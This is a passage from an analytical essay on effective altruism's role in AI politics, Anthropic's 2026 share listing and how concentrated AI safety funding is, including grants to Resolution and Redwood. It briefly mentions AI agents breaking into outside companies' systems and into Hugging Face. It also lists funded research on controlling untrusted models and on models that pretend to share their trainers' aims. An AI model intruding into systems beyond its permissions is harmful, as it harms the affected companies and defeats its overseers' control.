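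The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that fear of catastrophe could help the companies by leading to calls for a licensing system, in which a company needs permission to build advanced AI. Only a few large companies could meet the conditions, so licensing would entrench them, and some of them had ties to Open Philanthropy. The New American, a conservative magazine, repeated her argument along with a reply from Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine. Levine said that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

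Both sides were partly right. The money is well documented, and Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found AI and biosecurity staff funded by Open Philanthropy in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer had asked to look into AI. But the evidence that these people changed policy came largely from more than half a dozen researchers who already disagreed with them. A clause that a fellow had put in a bill against the senator's own inclination would have been more convincing. Levine's answer is also incomplete, because a funder can influence people it doesn't select. A fellow who hopes to work in AI safety later has a reason to guess what the field's largest funder likes, much as the managers at EA Funds did.

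Other outlets exaggerated the story a little when they retold it. Lazzaro (2023), summarising it in Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Open Philanthropy listed its grants on its website. The Washington Examiner wrote that Horizon's links to effective altruism "run deep" and cited the seed money first. Horizon does have a funding link to the movement, but the money reaches its fellows only indirectly, and someone can accept a salary from Horizon without having any opinion about effective altruism. The fellows' policy positions don't show whether they are effective altruists either. The Examiner article noted that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour limits on chip exports to China.

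### One acronym for seven movements

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's research on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped effective altruism with six other movements under one acronym in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in 2024. Supporters of four of these movements (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism) look forward to technology that lifts humanity above its present limits. The other two are rationalism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

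Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share people, donors and a vision of a technological utopia, and they trace that vision to twentieth-century eugenics. They place people who long for AGI and people who fear it in the same tradition, because both groups expect AGI to determine humanity's future. They would prefer engineers to build systems that have defined tasks and can be tested.

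Ozy Brennan replied in Asterisk Magazine that Gebru and Torres had treated several philosophies as a single movement and taken philosophers' thought experiments out of context.

MIRI's origins among futurists partly support Gebru and Torres's argument. But GiveWell began by comparing ordinary charities, and a donor who has paid for malaria nets on its advice since 2009 may never have read about the singularity. A movement's ancestry also doesn't show whether its current claims about AI are true. Someone who accepts everything Gebru and Torres write about eugenics still has to decide whether AI companies can control what they are building.

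### From the "Doomer Industrial Complex" to "Americanism"

Gebru and Torres blame this circle for the rush to build AGI, whereas David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI czar, accuses it of hindering that effort. In 2025 Sacks used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", modelled on Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex, for organisations linked to effective altruism that press for tougher regulation. He thinks such regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped these groups' funding.

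Sacks is right that many AI safety groups have had the same main funder and that many of them want more regulation. The comparison with the arms trade is weaker. Eisenhower worried about companies that earned more when the country armed itself. AI safety charities do depend on donors who fear AI, but the companies on the other side of the argument have far more money at stake.

Use of the label spread in September 2026. Several AI leaders had called for slower development after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and Trump called such fears a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in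 *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

The most detailed attack was a memo that reached Axios. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo was circulating inside the White House but was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. Later reports sometimes called it a White House memo, which overstated its authority. The memo listed Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and called his family's connections "The Anthropic knot". It also accused effective altruists of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and perhaps machine minds over Americans.

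Some of the memo's claims can be compared with what the movement believes and funds. MacAskill's definition counts everyone's welfare equally, so it doesn't rank foreigners above citizens, though the movement does send much of its money abroad, where a dollar usually buys more health. Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed shrimp two years before the memo, according to the list that forum readers compiled. The memo's claim about machine minds was better supported, since Good Ventures had reopened that subject in 2025. The memo also listed views on abortion and veganism that many conservatives would dislike, but did not directly connect them with Amodei.

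Curi and Caputo pointed out that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also called for AI development to slow down. The theory that one network produced the alarm does not easily explain this, since none of them runs a company that critics usually describe as an effective altruist project. Amodei was simply a convenient target. He had already fallen out with the administration that year, and one senior official said he was "a little too weird" for Trump.

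An individual can get the label in the same way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic because he feared that the AI companies would kill everyone. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, replied that Coxon had belonged to an organised group of effective altruists and "doomers" before he joined the industry, and that this network had helped him stage his exit. Goertzel is not a neutral witness, because he builds general AI himself. If he is right, newspapers that portrayed Coxon as a programmer with sudden doubts misled their readers, but the fear may still have been justified. Goertzel thought the fear seemed heartfelt, and Coxon reportedly left two months before he would have received his shares.

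Critics on the left used the name just as broadly. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) described a movement that gives Silicon Valley's rich an excuse for oligarchy. The photograph at the top of the article shows Eliezer Yudkowsky outside OpenAI, protesting against one of the companies that the rich had funded. His institute, MIRI, has disagreed with the movement's best-known figures for years.

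### What Anthropic's founders have said

Most of the evidence for calling Anthropic an effective altruist company concerns its founders' past. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) collected much of it, drawing on a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement with GiveWell to 2008.

| Date | Speaker | What they wrote or said |
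|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Dario Amodei, on GiveWell's blog | He was choosing between a tuberculosis charity and a vaccine charity for a $10,000 gift, and thought an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's |
| 2017 | Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, on their wedding website | They were "both excited about effective altruism" |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, in a New York Times podcast | He did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it" |
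| 2025 | Daniela Amodei, to Wired | "I don't identify with that terminology"; she thought the term a bit outdated |

Curi and Caputo reported that Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps shape Claude's character, has called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization".

Shultz thinks the Amodeis are "full of it", and they do have a long history with the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was not the expert on effective altruism, which is odd because she is married to a co-founder of GiveWell. But the statements don't contradict one another. She can have been excited about the idea in 2017 and not identify with its name eight years later, and her brother admitted a good deal of sympathy in 2023.

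Amodei was an early participant in the movement, but this record does not support the memo's larger claim that he is a founder. In the 2010 post, which is older than the movement's name, he compared charities by how much good they do, as GiveWell's readers did.

### The share prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. The company told investors that its public positions, stated values and executives' remarks had drawn "criticism from influential political figures" and might do so again. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists consequences the company feared, including investigations, selective application of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. The company also wrote that it expected to keep backing political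 groups and speaking about AI policy.

Anthropic's IPO filing does not name Trump, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) relayed Axios's view that the subtext was clear. In the passages that the press quoted, the company attributed the backlash to its positions on AI safety and regulation and did not mention effective altruism.

The order of events suggests that the label was used against Anthropic in a dispute that had other causes. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the government use them for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In August a district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech.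 In September, the month of the memo, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and the company asked for a rehearing. Nolan (2026) recounts these events in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Even if the Amodeis had no connection to effective altruism, the Pentagon would still have wanted those uses and Anthropic might still have refused.

On the cover pages of its S-1, Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It says that a trust will elect most of the directors, and that the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Investors who know the movement may hear longtermism in the stated purpose, while others will probably take it as an ordinary mission statement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that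 throughout the filing the company wanted to claim a great mission and also sound as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety.

### Who counts once the shares are sold

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and many of its employees became rich. Writers then had a new reason to ask how many of those employees were effective altruists, and their answers depended on what they counted as membership in the movement.

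Shultz counted open effective altruists, people who were "hiding in plain sight", and people who were at least "EA-curious". An employee could hardly get off that list by denying she was an effective altruist, because her denial could be taken as hiding. Shultz also points out that Anthropic encourages new staff to commit part of their shares to charity, and that some reportedly plan to give to organisations in the movement. The reported plans are much more useful evidence, because plenty of rich people give to charity without comparing causes.

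In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, published in UnHerd, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) wrote that several of Anthropic's bosses had "historical and personal ties" to the movement, and noted that Amodei denied any current affiliation. She wrote that being an effective altruist was not compulsory at the company, but "it probably helps". She cited a former employee who was asked in his job interview whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity, and who could not tell whether the offer depended on his answer. This is one person's recollection of a single interview, and a yes would not have shown that he was an effective altruist, since someone who tithes to a church could also have said yes.

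Stock also treats effective altruism as a form of utilitarianism, the theory that right actions are those that produce the most welfare. She jokes that such a theory lets people convince themselves that a mansion serves the general good. Self-deception is a real danger, and Bankman-Fried is a good example. But MacAskill's definition doesn't permit every act that increases total welfare, and someone can accept it while believing that fraud is always wrong.

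In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, published in Fortune, the economist Scharpf (2026) attacked the movement's claim to be new. The movement's central idea is to find out how much each dollar can do, which development economists had been testing for years. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, and Duflo and Banerjee helped to start a laboratory for such trials at MIT in 2003. The three won a Nobel prize in 2019. Early evaluators in the movement relied heavily on their results.

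She is right about the debt, but she also describes Anthropic's founders as "steeped in the EA orbit" and suggests that their altruism excuses a reckless business. If effective altruism is only cost-effective giving under a new name, as she argues in the first half, the founders' ties to it explain very little about how they run an AI company. Her definition also weakens part of Shultz's case, because weighing an adult's death against an infant's, as Amodei did in 2010, is ordinary work for a health economist.

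Scharpf also exaggerates the prospectus's warnings. She writes that more than 90 pages warn that the technology could endanger humanity, but Nolan counted about 94 pages for all the risks to the business, including competition, regulation and the economy. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions the danger to humanity's survival only briefly.

| Who is counting | Whom they count | Test they mainly use |
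|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | An institute that Open Philanthropy helped to start | Money |
| The memo's author | Amodei, his sister and her husband | People |
| Shultz | Anthropic staff who are open, hidden or curious | People and giving |
| Stock | Bosses with past ties, and utilitarians on the staff | People and beliefs |
| Scharpf | Anyone who measures good per dollar, and Anthropic's founders | Beliefs, then people |

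None of them lets what people say about themselves decide who belongs to the movement. That is understandable when the label has become embarrassing, but it gives the people they name no way to leave.

### How people inside describe themselves

People who work near the movement often call themselves "EA-adjacent". The phrase usually means that someone has friends or a job in the movement, or shares its concerns, but doesn't want to be called a member. It can reflect a real difference of opinion or be a polite way to avoid a question.

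The available head counts don't show how common it is for people to drop the label. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts people by what they did, regardless of what they call themselves. The survey behind the older estimate reaches people largely through the movement's own websites and newsletters, so someone who has dropped the label and stopped reading them is unlikely to answer. Every respondent in two successive surveys could accept the label even if half the people who once used it had left in between.

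The Centre has kept the name and wants to explain it better. Its head, Zachary Robinson, said in November 2026 that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", in an AFP interview published by eNCA as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He saw the attacks as a chance to open up, because people had become curious. Coefficient Giving did not mention the movement when it explained its new name, but the Centre would find that hard because its own name includes "effective altruism".

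Robinson also objected to equating effective altruism with AI safety. He agreed that AI gets the most emphasis now, but said that global health and development had received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". At the movement's conference in New York that October, Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, called it a movement based on values, not identity. On that view, someone who shares the values but refuses the name hasn't left the movement. This is close to Toner's argument that effective altruism is a question, and it would make both the critics' lists and the founders' denials rather pointless.

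### Disagreement or cost?

Someone may refuse the label because they think the movement is wrong, or because using it has become risky. The risk rose sharply when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and again in September 2026, when the administration began to use the name as an insult. For Anthropic, the risk was highest in the weeks when it was asking the public to buy its shares.

Declining the EA label is weaker evidence of disagreement when using the label has more drawbacks. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 100 share the movement's beliefs and 100 don't. In 2016 the label has few drawbacks, so only 20 of the believers decline it, along with 95 of the others. Someone who declines it then has an 83 per cent chance of disagreeing with the movement (95 out of 115). By 2026 the drawbacks have grown and 80 of the believers decline it, although none has changed their mind. The chance falls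 to 54 per cent (95 out of 175), barely above the 50 per cent for the group as a whole.

The most useful statements are those that people made when the EA label carried little risk. Daniela Amodei's wedding website suggests that she liked EA in 2017, before there was much reason to hide it. But Karnofsky was already wary of the label in 2015, when GiveWell's readers would have welcomed it, so his reservations can't have come from FTX.

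In his 2023 answer, Dario Amodei implied that he disagreed with part of the movement but didn't say which part. His sister called the term outdated, which is a comment on fashion rather than an objection to the movement's ideas. Both remarks are what one would expect from people for whom the name had become a nuisance, but neither rules out a deeper disagreement.

Oliver Habryka's reasons for leaving are much clearer. He told the movement's leaders and its main funder what he thought was wrong with it while his own organisation was short of money, so he clearly did not leave because the name was bad for business.

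## New money and its effect on priorities, 2026

Critics who think one movement controls AI safety usually point first to the field's funding. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks had used against the field, put that funding at $2.879 billion and attributed about $2.034 billion of it, or 71 per cent, to a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. A month later Anthropic's shares began trading, and many more people could afford to fund the field.

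### How concentrated is the funding?

Weiss-Blatt has spent years mapping hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier total of hers, more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy was already by far the largest donor. Her 2026 total includes projections as well as money already given, so the rise since 2025 doesn't show how much donors gave in between.

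She also left out $868 million. If none of that came from Coefficient Giving, including it lowers the funder's share to about 54 per cent ($2.034 billion out of $3.747 billion). If all of it did, the share rises to 77 per cent. The projections could also change the result. If, for example, $500 million of Coefficient Giving's figure were projected money that it never paid, the original 71 per cent would fall to 64 per cent.

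Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts Coefficient Giving at about 60 per cent of "external" AI safety funding, which presumably excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It lists only $336 million in AI safety funding from Coefficient Giving, a sixth of Weiss-Blatt's figure. Part of the gap is due to the wiki's older data, which includes a little over $4 billion in grants for all causes, while Coefficient Giving now reports more than $7 billion. The two sources also define the field differently. Because their dollar figures differ so much, the similarity of the two shares is partly luck, but only a large error would bring either share below half.

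An organisation should worry more about its own dependence on one funder than about the field's. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their contribution to GiveWell's operating expenses at 20 per cent. In 2017 Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of any grantee's budget, but it has exceeded that limit with its largest AI safety grants.

### Resolution, Redwood and Project Tailwind

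In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit formerly called Sequent, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which would be its only funder at first. $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is nearly eleven times the total of the five grants MIRI received from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020.

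Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, and run careful experiments alongside it. It argues that it needs so much money because AI companies have tight-knit teams and vast computing power, while the people trying to understand the danger work at academic speed or in small nonprofits. It therefore pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer. It will also pass a small part of the grant to researchers elsewhere. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's programme officer had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research before a grant of $500,000.

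Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris's organisation, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could call on Redwood to investigate because a donor had already been paying for Redwood's staff.

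Few groups can absorb sums like these. Coefficient Giving is trying to get more of them started through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that cites "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

AI safety was not the main beneficiary of the faster spending. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would put $4.5 billion into GiveWell's recommendations over three years, including $2 billion for malaria. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than the then-record total of just over $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes in 2025.

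Reid argued that much more money is coming from Good Ventures and other donors, and that a donor does the most good by keeping the yearly total for a cause steady. For example, a donor that has $2 billion for two years and expects others to add $1 billion in the second year should spend $1.5 billion in the first year and $500 million in the second, so that the cause gets $1.5 billion each year. Reid added that grantees need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums. He was writing about global health, but both points would also justify paying Resolution early, before people who have grown rich from AI start to give.

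### Choosing among proposals

Coefficient Giving's grantees share many of its views, but this is weak evidence that it changed their minds, because it may have picked people who already agreed.

Funders can change a field a great deal just by choosing whom to fund, even if nobody changes their mind about which topic is better. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between topics A and B. The main funder prefers A and pays for 60 positions, all on A. Other donors have no preference and pay for 40, split evenly between the two topics. A ends up with 80 researchers and B with 20.

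Open Philanthropy (2025) published a guide to about twenty areas it wanted to fund through its 2025 call for technical research. The areas included tests of whether people can keep control of a model they don't trust, experiments on models that only pretend to share their trainers' aims, and several ways of reading a model's internal workings. Researchers could tell from the list whether the largest funder had asked for the work they had in mind.

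But the list was broad, and its last entry, "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", could cover almost anything. People whose work the funder doesn't want can also look elsewhere. On Manifund, a site where individuals with their own budgets choose projects, two of these individuals gave $100,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. Some projects find it easier than others to raise money elsewhere. A comment on the same site named four groups that bring newcomers into AI safety and said three of them struggle to get money from institutions.

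The more often projects that Coefficient Giving narrowly rejects go ahead with other funding, the weaker the effect of its selection has been. Lightcone survived Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024, but it is well known and has a loyal readership, so its survival is poor evidence of what happens to unknown applicants.

### Guessing what the funder wants

Applicants may also change their plans before they apply. Open Philanthropy staff knew about this risk, and one had once declined to give a researcher an opinion for fear that grantees would adapt to it. But in 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* opened by telling applicants that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that the field should prepare for systems with goals that nobody gave them.

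Publishing a list is fairer than leaving applicants to guess, because people without friends at the funder get the same information as everyone else. A list also makes it easier for applicants to write what the funder wants to read.

Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wished that the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He wanted to thank people who had taken such risks and failed, because they had received neither money nor praise. He started a list of their work but gave up because he was uncomfortable deciding whom to leave out, so his post gives no examples.

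Shlegeris replied that ambition isn't always good for the field. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, had tried its approach. But he thought the effort to understand the inner workings of neural networks had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the researchers could have done more useful work instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. If other researchers agree with him, they may avoid grand projects mainly because they don't believe in them, not because of the funder's taste.

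Two months after Braun's post, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, made its largest technical grant to a group whose announcement had a section headed "The time for ambitious alignment funding is now". The grant is hard to reconcile with a general bias against ambition at Coefficient Giving, though one grant to a new organisation does little to help a researcher decide what to put in a $200,000 application.

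To separate guessing from agreement, someone could look at researchers who don't need the grants, such as tenured professors. If they choose much the same problems as the grantees, the field probably agrees on what matters. If the grantees shifted to the listed topics in the months after the list came out and the professors did not, that would be fairly good evidence that the list caused the shift.

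### Paying for a whole team

A grant to an existing group adds to work already under way, but Resolution was a new nonprofit. It dates only from June 2026 and announced its grant in the second week of July. Counting back six weeks from the announcement puts its first conversation with Coefficient Giving in May at the latest, so the funder was talking to the founders before the organisation existed, or at least before it was public.

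The dates don't show whose idea it was to automate alignment research. Resolution had argued for it in its own launch announcement, and people who publish a manifesto usually held its views before anyone offered them funding. The published conditions for the last $52 million don't require any particular finding, and Resolution has said that finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard would also count as a result.

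Project Tailwind gives Coefficient Giving a larger part in setting priorities. The funder is seeking founders for work that nobody has taken on, so some of the resulting organisations may exist because it thought they should. This could be good for the field, because a funder that reads hundreds of proposals may notice serious, neglected problems that individual researchers miss.

A new team's influence also depends on where its people come from. Resolution adds people to the field if it hires mathematicians who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated. But if it hires people away from small safety groups by paying more, Coefficient Giving has in effect moved them from the problems they had chosen to the one it preferred. A list of where Resolution's first fifty employees worked before would largely show which has happened.

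### Borrowed judgement

Coefficient Giving openly offers its opinions to other donors. Its *Custom grant portfolios* invites them to draw on a pool of vetted grants and cites more than 5,000 formal investigations since 2012 as a reason to trust it.

Donors who follow the same adviser add money to the field without adding a second opinion. Suppose a careful grantmaker wrongly rejects one good project in five. If three donors judge independently, all three will reject a good project 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If two of them copy the first, all three will reject it 20 per cent of the time. Weiss-Blatt's map would show the donors the same way in both cases. The funder's real share of decisions could therefore be higher than its share of the money.

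It is uncertain how much outside donors copy Coefficient Giving's choices. Luke Muehlhauser had reported that the outside donors his team advised declined most of its recommendations, so they clearly used some judgment of their own. But they may still have chosen only from the list they were given, in which case they would never have seen the projects the team rejected. The better test is whether they sometimes fund projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

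Copying is also often sensible, because a person who has just become rich and has no staff would probably do more harm by guessing than by relying on an experienced adviser.

### The money in AI company shares

Anthropic's listing on 19 November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It had already pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a charitable fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, describes the fund and the other large pools of money:

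| Source | Size | Who controls the giving |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% of the shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price | Anthropic, through a company it wholly owns |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of each founder's shares | The founders |
| Anthropic's staff | About half take part in donation matching; some early hires got three dollars from the company for every dollar they gave | The individual employees |
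| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in October 2026 | The foundation, which also appoints OpenAI's board |

Even a small part of these sums would change the figures for the whole field. On Weiss-Blatt's count, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to half if it gave nothing more and other donors added $1.19 billion, which is 1.6 per cent of Anthropic's fund.

AI safety groups may not get even that. Anthropic says much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, will continue inside the company, and the fund is for other kinds of giving. The use it has mentioned is helping with AI's effects on jobs. It has also ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving, which excludes part of what campaigners for AI regulation do.

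Berger told Ben Smith that wealth from AI might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. This modelled figure covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. If 1 per cent of it went to AI safety, the field would get $400 million a year, which is more than Coefficient Giving has spent on AI safety in its whole history, according to Longterm Wiki.

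### If the shares fall

In October 2026 Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects in effective altruism and AI safety, wrote questions for a strategy summit, and about five people with knowledge of the subject commented on them. His first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had estimated 10 per cent, and said their own guess would have been higher. These are informal guesses, and the exact number is too unreliable to plan a budget around.

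He then asked how much of the field's money would go with it. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the staff of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, had much of their wealth tied up in AI. An organisation with four such donors could lose them all in the same bad week on the stock market, so having four donors instead of one protects it less than it seems to.

Longterm Wiki estimated in 2026 that effective altruist causes could expect $27 billion to $76 billion from Anthropic shares when the company was worth $380 billion, and $42 billion to $119 billion at about $595 billion. The second range is the first scaled up with the price. On the same basis, the listing price would give roughly $107 billion to $300 billion, and an 80 per cent fall would reduce that to $21 billion to $60 billion. Even the bottom of that range is three times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes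 since 2014. If the estimate is roughly right, a crash would still leave plenty of money, and would mainly hurt groups that had hired staff based on promises made when the price was at its peak. Donors can limit this harm by selling early and keeping the gift in cash.

One commenter thought a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be far less useful in a world where AI had stalled. This is true if the shares fall because the technology disappoints. Chen pointed out that they might fall for other reasons, for example if the government shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. AI would then be just as dangerous, but there would be much less money to deal with the danger.

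### Conflicts of interest

In September 2026 Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation into what he called the "Anthropic Network". He claimed that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about sixteen months earlier, and that this was most of its portfolio. He also claimed that the organisations behind METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, depend on that stock, and that the same money pays for journalism warning of AI catastrophe. He concluded that the network promotes both the warnings and the proposed solution, and that it can't afford to let Anthropic fail.

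Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first round, so a large holding is plausible, but Bass's figures are unconfirmed. Bass also overstates his case when he says METR is on Anthropic's "payroll", because a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic is separate from the company. In early 2026 Moskovitz personally gave $10 million to MIRI, separately from Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, which counts against Bass's theory. MIRI campaigns for governments to halt the work on which Anthropic's value depends, and an investor who only wanted to protect the stock would not have funded that.

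If the holding is as large as Bass thinks, it still creates a conflict of interest. A funder with Anthropic shares would profit from gentle reviews of Anthropic and harsh ones of OpenAI, even if it never acted on that incentive. Stan makes a related point about Redwood, that independent scrutiny of the AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth.

The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a similar case at SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. The article reports that SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round and is an observer on its board, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. It notes that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest SaferAI isn't simply being friendly, but argues that the arrangement is still wrong, as it would be if an early investor in a drug company funded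 the institute that tests the drug. A critical rating is good evidence against crude bias, but it can't show how critical the rating would have been with another funder. Testing that would require comparing SaferAI's ratings with those of an evaluator that uses the same documents and takes no money from AI investors.

Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026, to limit its own conflict of interest, it committed to giving any shares it receives from these investments to a malaria charity. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the purpose is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures would keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving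 funds.

This promise is better than disclosure alone, but it has two gaps. First, it concerns future investments and does not appear to cover Anthropic shares that Good Ventures already owns. Second, Coefficient Giving is also a large donor to the same charity, and gave it its largest grant yet in August 2026. If the charity gains $100 million from shares, Coefficient Giving could give it $100 million less and spend the money elsewhere, so it would still benefit from a rising share price. That benefit would be much less direct, though, and a malaria charity has no reason to take sides on AI regulation.

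### Will the new donors be independent?

Some other funders already choose their own subjects. In autumn 2026 Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis worked with Macroscopic Ventures, which gave around $30 million in 2025 for work on the welfare of AI systems and on threats such as the misuse of AI by fanatics. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Anthropic's first two funding rounds among Macroscopic's past investments, so Macroscopic may have reason to want Anthropic to do well even if it disagrees with Coefficient Giving about what to fund.

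Lightcone, which lost Good Ventures' support in 2024, is trying to make it easier for donors to act separately. Lightcone Commons lets them draw on several evaluators, split the cost of a project with others and keep control of their own money, without promising anything in advance. It has completed its first round of grants. Oliver Habryka had discussed his plans with Chen and called philanthropy "one of the most cursed games". The platform deals with part of the copying problem, since a donor can follow an evaluator who disagrees with Coefficient Giving. Even if most donors follow the same two or three evaluators, that will be an improvement on having one dominant evaluator.

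Anthropic's employees could make a bigger difference because there are so many of them. Thousands of people deciding separately would fund some projects that no committee would approve. But they all work for the same company, and while they hold its shares, they lose money when it does badly. An employee who sells those shares and then funds an evaluator that criticises Anthropic, or a campaign against its next training run, gives the field support it could not get from another donor with the same shares and the same adviser.
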